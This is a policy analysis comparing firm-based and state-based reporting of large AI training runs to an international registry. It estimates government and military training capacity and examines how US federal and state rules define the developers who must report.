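# Government and military AI training runs in an international registry: reporting by firms compared with declarations by states

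## What is a registry of AI training runs, and who would report to it?

A registry of AI training runs is a proposed record, held by an international body, of the largest computing jobs that produce AI models. Each entry would state who ran the job, where and when, and how much computing it took. Nobody had built such a registry by early December 2026, and the people who propose one disagree about whether the companies that train the models or the states where the training happens should file the reports. The choice may make little difference for a company training a chatbot, since the run would be reported either way, but it may determine whether a run inside a defence ministry or a state laboratory is recorded at all.

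### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them. Training sets these numbers. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and this repeats through all the training data. A training run is one continuous use of computing power to produce or substantially improve a model in this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets the threshold for a large run at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and adds that a practical scheme might start far higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips.

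Almost all the work in a training run is arithmetic. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a run's size is usually measured by the total number of these operations. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. Legal texts use both measures.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the main reason for measuring a training run by the computing it uses rather than by what the model can do. A developer can calculate the computing beforehand, but people often discover a model's abilities only after training, or even after release. More computing and more data have also, so far, reliably produced more capable models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds some practical reasons. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that fill large buildings,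 so outsiders can find them and suppliers can withhold them. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

A reporting threshold is the number of FLOP above which a training run must be reported. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports at 10^26 FLOP. The thresholds in proposals for international agreements vary much more widely. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four name a threshold. The strictest would license or monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban them above 10^24 FLOP. The two most permissive would start regulating runs at 10^25 FLOP and ban them above 10^27 FLOP.

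A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. The computing used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, a threshold set at today's frontier will be about a thirtieth of the frontier in two and a half years, and many more runs will cross it. A run's size may also become a worse guide to danger, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A developer can build on an existing model, or let a finished model compute for longer each time it answers. *Beyond Training* finds no existing threshold rule that counts the computing a model does when it answers. A registry of training runs would miss it too, whoever reported to the registry.

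### Working out the size of a run

Four quantities give the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

A chip's peak speed is how fast it could compute if it never had to wait for data or for other chips. The peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, is about 10^15 FLOP per second, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with that peak. A training run achieves only part of the peak because its chips spend some of their time waiting.

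Take 50,000 H100-equivalents that work at 40% of peak for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This run passes 10^26 FLOP on its 58th day. The same machines could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in under twelve days, based on Belfield's figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for that model. By the same formula, a developer needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and about 3,200 to reach 10^25. Anyone who knows the size of a government's largest computer can therefore estimate whether it could handle a reportable run.

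Outsiders can rarely observe the share of peak. If those 50,000 chips achieve 25% instead of 40%, the total is 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the 10^26 line. An inspector who had counted every chip and every day still could not tell from those counts whether the run crossed the line.

### What an entry might hold

The most detailed early design was for a national registry of models. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that each government keep a confidential database of the most capable models, without requiring licences or setting safety standards. A model would qualify if its training took 10^26 FLOP, or if its training data or active parameters exceeded a set limit. The compute threshold was lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as nuclear weaponry, biological sequences and cyber-attacks. About 32 H100-equivalents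 can reach that threshold in 90 days at 40% of peak performance.

The developer would give its legal name and registration number, the model's size, the amount of computing used (to within 10%), the amount and type of data, an outline of the design, its security measures, and the results of any safety tests it had done. It would review the entry twice a year.

An international registry could record only the developer, location, size in FLOP, start and end dates, and safety tests of each run. Even location is contentious. McKernon and colleagues advised against collecting detailed hardware information, partly because the location of a computing centre could help someone attack it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise warns that location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. A defence ministry would presumably object to reporting location and size, and an entry without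 them would give only the developer, the dates and the safety tests.

The 2024 design's rules also rest on the assumption that companies do the reporting. Developers had to register a model before giving the public access to it. The main penalty for not registering was the loss of business customers, who could use only registered models, and there were also fines set as a percentage of turnover. These rules make sense for a company selling a model, but an intelligence agency that trains one for its own analysts never releases it and has no customers or turnover. A registry meant to include such an agency would need a different sanction and a different trigger for registration, most obviously the training run itself.

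### The state of international proposals

Governments are still discussing whether to create a body that could hold a registry. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the United States nor China had signed when the statement came out (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In October, about 400 researchers were still calling for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

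The United States opposes the idea. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press the G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The White House science adviser then told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

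Two newer arrangements serve other purposes. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a body for co-operation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. As announced, that channel is for incidents that have already begun, and the announcement contains no promise to give notice of training runs.

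### Two reporting routes

Reports could reach a registry in two ways:

- **Firm-based reporting:** AI developer → registry
- **State-based declaration:** AI developer or government agency → national authority → registry

The national authority is the office in each state that collects domestic information and files the state's declarations with the international registry. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would have developers notify "their host government or a designated international body" before training a highly capable model. Under Belfield's scheme, companies would notify their own government of a planned run, and an International AI Agency, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor the national systems.

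Having companies report directly to an international registry would be simple. Belfield expected that international rules would need to cover only five to ten of the biggest companies, and each of them can calculate the figure it would have to report. But an international body has no police or courts to compel a company to answer. McKernon and colleagues proposed a national registry largely for this reason.

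Sending company reports through a government does not add the government's own runs to the registry. The domestic stage of Belfield's scheme is meant to assure a government that *companies* are not training in secret on its territory. If a national authority only forwards what companies tell it, the registry receives the same list as under firm-based reporting, only later. A full state-based declaration also requires the state to declare what its own ministries, laboratories and armed forces train.

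### Declaring a run and checking the declaration

The rules so far have dealt almost entirely with the duty to file a declaration, and very little with how anyone else could check that it is true and complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical means of confirming that developers have reported their computing accurately or disclosed every relevant run. The reported figures therefore rest largely on the developer's word, even when the developer is an ordinary company.

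The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. In one check it describes, compute providers, the businesses that rent out computing power, would confirm that a developer had given notice before letting it use their machines. That could work well for a developer who rents, but an agency that owns its computers has no outside provider to confirm that it gave notice.

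A false declaration can misstate the size of a run or omit the run entirely. Omission is the greater worry for government training, and the formula is little help against it because nobody can count the chips in a building they do not know about. A duty to declare military runs still has some value, even if others can check it only poorly, because it makes an otherwise lawful undeclared run a breach that a leaked document or satellite picture can expose.

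### Seven kinds of run

"Government training" covers a wide range of arrangements. Ordered roughly by closeness to the state, with the most distant first, the possibilities are:

1. **Ordinary commercial run:** a private company trains a model for its own business.
2. **Commercial run under a defence contract:** a private company trains a model that a defence body has ordered and pays for.
3. **Run by a state-owned company:** a firm trains the model, and the state owns the firm.
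4. **University run on a public supercomputer:** academics train a model on a machine that public money provides.
5. **Run at a contractor-operated laboratory:** the government owns the laboratory, and a company or university manages it.
6. **In-house military or intelligence run:** an armed force or agency trains a model with its own staff on computers it controls.
7. **Nationalised project:** the state takes control of leading AI development and directs the training itself.

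A government training run is one that a state body carries out, commissions or controls. This includes runs under defence contracts, in contractor-operated laboratories, by the military itself and in nationalised projects. A run by a state-owned company counts if the state directs it rather than only owning shares in the company, and a university's run counts if a public body commissioned it.

Training runs can also move from companies to governments. Besides company notices, Belfield explores a US-led public-private partnership with allied countries that would gradually absorb the separate frontier projects. If one government did something similar by nationalising its leading developers, it would take over the country's largest runs, and a registry that depended on company reports could lose its most important entries.

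Of the seven kinds of run, a reporting duty on companies covers the ordinary commercial run but not the in-house military run, because no company carries it out. Whether it covers the kinds in between depends on how the law defines a developer and what it exempts. A duty on states could in principle cover all seven, since every run takes place on some state's territory or under its control, but a state would have to accept that duty for its own armed forces and then comply with it. Neither duty would cover runs below the reporting threshold, so much depends on whether governments train models large enough to meet it.

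## How much large-scale AI training do governments and militaries do?

As far as outsiders can see, governments and militaries do very little large-scale AI training. The state-backed runs described below each took less than 10^25 FLOP, while the largest commercial runs passed 10^26 some time ago, and armed forces mostly use models trained by companies. But nearly all the evidence comes from what owners choose to announce, and at least one government weapons laboratory has a computer that could pass 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

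### Who owns the computers

In 2019 the most powerful known AI computer was Summit, at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the company xAI, with 200,000 chips and more than fifty times Summit's performance. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, estimates that the private sector's share of world capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset behind those figures. The public share in that dataset fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership make up the rest.

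Much of the change is due to spending. The two most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. The dataset counts universities as "public" too, so ministries and armed forces must control a share smaller than 15%, though it has no separate figure for them.

Pilz and colleagues built the dataset by searching the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster," first in successive twelve-day windows and then country by country. A language model extracted names and chip counts, and people checked each machine. The team also used company announcements, papers about well-known models, and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. They included machines with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. The dataset covers about 500 machines, which they estimate make up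 10–20% of world capacity.

All of these methods depend on published information. If a defence ministry secretly bought 30,000 chips, the searches would probably find nothing. Pilz and colleagues believe they cover government machines better than industry's, because governments tend to be more open about their projects. That seems right for science laboratories, which want researchers to know about their computers, but we can infer little from it about intelligence agencies. Owners can also become less open. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022, after the United States had sanctioned several of the country's supercomputing centres.

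Chip ownership gives a second, rougher check. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The other 29% is therefore about 5 million H100-equivalents, spread among smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, governments and everyone else. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of that remainder. A secret state programme as large as OpenAI's would be hard to fit into these figures because it would take up a third of the remainder, but one just large enough for a single reportable run would be smaller than the rounding error.

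The models look even more commercial than the computers. The AI Index counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, universities alone made one, and two fall under "other". Its list of the twenty most productive organisations contains companies, universities and a non-profit institute, but no government agency or armed force. As with the computers, though, the count could miss secret work. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being highly cited, and it is hard for a secret model to meet these criteria without becoming publicly known.

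### Using a company's model

Most publicly known military AI involves no government training. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is a portal that gives staff access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It offered Google's Gemini first, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). About three million military and civilian workers have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The new versions are called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government (TechRadar, *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*). The large training runs behind these chatbots were ordinary commercial runs, which companies would report anyway.

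Arrangements for secret networks are much the same. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their models on its classified networks, including those that carry secret data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the military uses the model through the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the safety systems around it, and OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved. The government does not train any models under these terms.

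A model can use secret documents without being trained on them. In a retrieval system, the documents are kept in a separate, secure library, and the model looks up passages to use in its answers. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so there is no training run to register. Fortune (2026) describes companies selling such systems to the US government.

### Adapting a company's model

The Pentagon wants to use classified data for training as well as retrieval. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to put a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and train it on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials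 planned to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

The military also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. How often a model refuses depends partly on its training, so meeting such a request could require more training.

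Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army had taken a version of Llama, a model that the US company Meta lets anyone download, and trained it further for military questions. They called the result ChatBIT. They could train it without any company taking part or knowing about it.

How large are such runs? A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose an agency takes a model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on 100 billion tokens of intercepted messages and reports:

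6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^11) ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/2,400 of 10^26 and less than half of the 10^23 threshold that McKernon and colleagues proposed for models trained on dangerous data. A bigger model, or long training by trial and error, could take far more computing, but a typical military adaptation probably falls well below any current legal threshold. A registry that counts only the new computing would therefore miss it, whether firms or states did the reporting. An adaptation may also change what a model will do for an army more than one would expect from the size of the run.

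### Training from scratch

Some states do pay for models built from nothing. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B in 2023. China Telecom, a state-owned company, released TeleChat2-115B in 2024. In Switzerland, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus on a public supercomputer called Alps and released it in 2025. Their developers published the number of parameters and tokens, so the rule of thumb gives a size for each:

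| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| TeleChat2-115B | 115 billion | 10 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

All three fall short of 10^25 FLOP by less than a factor of three, and are far below 10^26. Later state-backed models may well have exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

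A count of government computers would miss the Falcon run, because the institute rented its chips from Amazon. Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can use private machines through the cloud. States can also help pay for very large computers and leave the training to companies. Epoch AI's table of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi and another in France, both with mixed public and private backing, and lists OpenAI and the French company Mistral as their users.

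In the United States, the government would most likely train models from scratch in the Energy Department's laboratories, nearly all of which are run by contractors. Beaumont (2025) reported the launch of the Genesis Mission, under which the department is to combine its laboratories' computers and scientific data in one platform and use it to train models for research. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the presidential directive on AI in defence and intelligence, orders the Energy Secretary to use the mission to develop AI for national security as well, including with private partners.

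Set against the seven kinds of run, the public examples look like this:

| Kind of run | Example | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial run | The models behind GenAI.mil | Uses a finished model |
| Commercial run under a defence contract | Planned training on classified data | Has a company's model adapted |
| Run by a state-owned company | TeleChat2-115B | Owns the firm that trains from scratch |
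| University run on a public supercomputer | Apertus | Pays for training from scratch |
| Run at a contractor-operated laboratory | Genesis Mission research models | Plans to train its own, or adapt others |
| In-house military or intelligence run | ChatBIT | Adapts a downloadable model |
| Nationalised project | None known | – |

Falcon counts as a government training run because a government institute carried it out, but it does not fit neatly into any row. The institute is not a military body and, as far as is known, is not managed by a contractor.

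### How long would a public supercomputer need?

What governments have trained is a poor guide to what they could train. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has about 38,000 AI chips with a combined peak of 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP per second, according to Pilz and colleagues. If it achieved 40% of that peak, the time to reach 10^26 FLOP would be:

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^19 × 0.40) ≈ 1.74 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 201 days

Forty per cent may be too high. Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, reached 38% for a model with 22 billion parameters and 32% for one with a trillion, using only part of the machine. At 32%, the run would take 251 days.

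El Capitan belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps to design and maintain US nuclear weapons. It has 22% of the performance of Colossus, or about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak performance, it would take 66 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, assuming that no one else used the machine during that time. This would interrupt the laboratory's weapons simulations, but a government could order it.

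A run of that size would no longer be among the largest. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. El Capitan would need eleven months to match that, and Frontier would need about two and three-quarter years. The leading developers no longer publish enough information to determine the exact size of their newest runs. If the largest runs have kept doubling in size every six months since Grok 4, they now use 3 or 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

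The gap in hardware is as wide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 2.2 million), roughly forty times the computing power of El Capitan. OpenAI used about half of its computing that year to serve users, but if it had used all those chips for one training run at 40% of peak performance, the run would have passed 10^26 FLOP in less than two days.

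The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew four- to five-fold a year, so public machines have been losing ground to the frontier. A reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, however, stays fixed. If public machines keep growing at that rate, the leading one two years after El Capitan will be able to reach the threshold in about 18 days, compared with El Capitan's 66. More government computers will therefore be able to carry out a reportable run, even though such a run will matter less and less beside the commercial ones.

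Some of the new machines may beat that trend. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its Argonne laboratory. That is around 230,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion rates, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks. In Saudi Arabia the state-backed company Humain plans to start with 18,000 chips of a similar generation, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as El Capitan.

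### Why a military might want a model of its own

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows why an army might hesitate to keep buying AI from companies, even though they are far ahead. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that AI companies give the military unrestricted access to their models, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses related to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it must be free to use the software for "all lawful purposes", and later designated the company a supply-chain risk.

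Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the mistake had been to depend on a single model, whoever made it, and that the remedy was to have several. For now, the Pentagon has responded by finding more suppliers, which helps if one of them objects to a use but would not help much if they all did.

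A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But any company that updates its model or runs the safety systems around it has some of this ability, and OpenAI's agreement expressly keeps those systems under OpenAI's control. If that ability is a security risk, the state has reason to hold the model on its own machines, and perhaps to train one itself.

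US policy already allows for this. Under the June 2026 memorandum, defence and intelligence agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source models first, but they may "develop AI technologies internally" where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum orders a plan to give the agencies enough computing power, which should include new high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale".

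None of this is an order to train a frontier model. The facilities might only run companies' models, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum refers to running future AI systems there. But chips that run a large model can usually train one too, if the connections between them are fast enough. Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading inadequate connections would cost roughly 10–20% as much as the whole machine. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the public text may not be the full policy.

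### Proposals to nationalise AI development

A government short of chips and engineers could also take over companies that have both. The best-known official proposal in this direction came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted the government to have authority to sign broad, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the project to have the highest priority for supplies.

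The commission's plan was named after the Manhattan Project, but it was a plan for very large contracts. The original project also used contractors, but the army directed it. Under the commission's plan, the companies might have kept training the models and could in principle have reported the runs, unless the contracts or the law forbade it.

The case for such a programme starts from competition with China. If the first country to build general AI gains a lasting military lead, leaving its development to companies that answer to investors looks reckless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that start-ups could not protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and he predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. A single programme could also pool computing power that is now divided among rivals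 who repeat much of one another's work. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading US developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that the plan assumes China would let the United States build a decisive weapon. They expect China to resist, first with spying and cyber-attacks on the training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. The project could not stay hidden as the Manhattan Project did, because its buildings and power supply would be too large. They expect a stand-off in which any state that seeks dominance risks sabotage, and they call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

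This is a good argument against announcing a race, but it is weaker as a prediction that governments will stay out of training. It depends on rivals being able to tell when a project has become dangerous and being willing to risk a war over it. It is also not specific to nationalisation, because a private project close to the same goal would be just as threatening. A state that took control of existing data centres would not need to build a conspicuous new compound, at least at first.

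Since 2024 the US government has moved closer to the companies without taking any of them over. The order that launched the Genesis Mission compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission is for scientific research. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets two presidential directives from June 2026, including the national security memorandum, as a shift to a more "custodial" stance. R&D World reported that Trump raised the idea of the public owning part of the AI companies that same month, though he said only that officials would study it. A public stake without control would not make the companies' training runs government runs.

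The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 is a coordinating body, not a nationalised AI project. Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a task force that will coordinate federal AI efforts and consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others. Clayton leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. The other members include Michael of the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the vice-president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Neither account mentions chips, laboratories or any plan to train a model. The week before, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. Still, the task force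 puts the head of the intelligence services in charge of AI policy, which could make a later government project easier to organise.

### What company reports would miss

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a registry that relied on reporting by companies would probably miss very few runs today. There is no public evidence that any government has trained a model that large on its own account. A secret run is possible, since the hardware exists and the ownership data could not reveal it, but a state that wants a capable model can buy a better one than it could train. At 10^25 FLOP the conclusion is less certain, because state-backed developers were already close to that threshold between 2023 and 2025.

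The strictest proposal for an international agreement would cover more state training, because it would monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban them above 10^24. All three of the state-backed models above exceed the ban threshold, and one of them came from a company. The proposal would also start to cover military adaptations of commercial models.

Government training at the 10^26 scale could grow faster than the building of new computers suggests. Solstice and the planned high-security facilities will take time to build and fill, and outsiders may get some warning of them. Renting is quicker, as Abu Dhabi's institute showed with Falcon. Nationalisation could be quickest, because control can pass on the day a law or an emergency order takes effect. A government that took over OpenAI alone would gain about forty times the computing power of El Capitan. After a takeover, the company's next frontier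 run might be missing from a registry of company reports, even if it used the same buildings and much of the same staff as the one before.

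## Which government training runs would duties on developers miss?

The reporting rules drafted in the United States since 2023 would almost certainly miss a training run that an armed force or intelligence agency carries out with its own staff. They could also miss a run by an agency that has taken over a company's laboratory. Whether they would cover a run at a contractor-operated laboratory depends on the rule. Under all of these rules, developers report to their own government or publish, and send nothing to an international registry. But a registry that relied on company reports would need to define who must report, and its drafters would probably start from the wording of these rules.

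### The 2024 Commerce rule

The closest thing so far to a duty to register training runs is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The 2023 executive order had required the department to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), developers would email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter about any run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would reply with questions about security, ownership of the model's parameters and safety test results, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. Commerce never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

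The rule defined "company" broadly to cover any organised group of persons, for profit or not, and Commerce gave academic institutions and research centres as examples. The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", which meant US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and any entity organised under the laws of the United States or any jurisdiction within it.

That wording covers a contractor-operated laboratory. The Energy Department owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which houses the El Capitan supercomputer, but a private limited liability company runs it. That company is organised under US law, it runs a research centre, and its staff would conduct the training, and the rule did not exempt it.

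Commerce may not have had such a laboratory in mind, though. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". It also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about the country's industrial base. The rule treats the Defense Department and other agencies as users of such information and does not suggest that they might have to supply it. Developers also had to file by email, which a laboratory could not lawfully have used to send details of a classified run.

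The rule probably doesn't cover an agency that trains a model itself, though one could argue that the Energy Department is also an entity organised under US law. US courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government unless the text shows otherwise, and everything else in the rule suggests that it is meant for private reporters.

The rule had another trigger, which concerned computers. Anyone who acquired, built or came into possession of a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second would have had to report it, whether or not they trained anything on it. That is equal to 100,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan has less than half as much, so it would have escaped this test even if the laboratory counted as a reporter. A cluster sitting exactly at the limit and achieving 40% of its peak could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days:

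10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The cluster test would have missed a machine able to do a reportable run in a month. Solstice, planned for the Argonne laboratory, would be more than double the test's limit. If the rule were revived with the same numbers, it would matter in practice whether it covered contractor-operated laboratories.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It imposes duties on "frontier developers", defined as persons who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

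Most of the important duties fall on large developers. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The second duty matters here because it covers models the developer has not released.

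The word "person" in SB 53 probably does not include public bodies. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined "person" with a list that ended in "any other nongovernmental organization", and a court would probably give the word much the same meaning in SB 53. SB 53 deals with public computing separately. It creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cluster for research, and the act's summary attaches no frontier-developer duties to it.

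New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and uses the same $500 million revenue test for its main duties. The state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Illinois has a third law of this type. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

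None of those is a notice that a run has begun. A company could comply fully with SB 53 without the public knowing when, where or on how many chips it had trained its latest model. An international registry could use these laws' definition of a developer, but it would have to draw on the abandoned Commerce rule to decide what an entry should contain.

### The federal bills of 2026

Several bills before Congress would apply nationwide. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. The bill followed a broader draft by the same two members, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.

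The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The model must also be made available or used in commerce. "Entity" is broader than "person", but the references to commerce narrow the definition. An intelligence agency that trains a model for its own analysts and never sells it is hard to describe as operating in commerce, although US courts have sometimes interpreted that term very broadly.

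The duties come in three tiers:

| Tier | Test over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the 10^26 run | Publish a report when deploying a model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
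| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

Even if an agency or laboratory did count as a frontier developer, it would almost certainly stay in the lowest tier. If the whole $600 million price of El Capitan counted as AI spending, the laboratory would still need to spend another $400 million within three years to reach the middle tier. Developers in the lowest tier must publish a report only when they make a model available to a third party, so an agency that kept its model internal would only have to report incidents.

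Under the registration duty, a large developer would file its name, addresses, main owners and contact details, and the government would publish a list of registered developers. The form has no entry for training runs, so the duty would not start a registry of them.

The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This narrows the list of harms that a developer must assess, but does not exempt government developers. A company that sells a model to the army need not assess harms from the army's lawful use of it, but must still report the theft of the model's parameters or a loss of control over the model.

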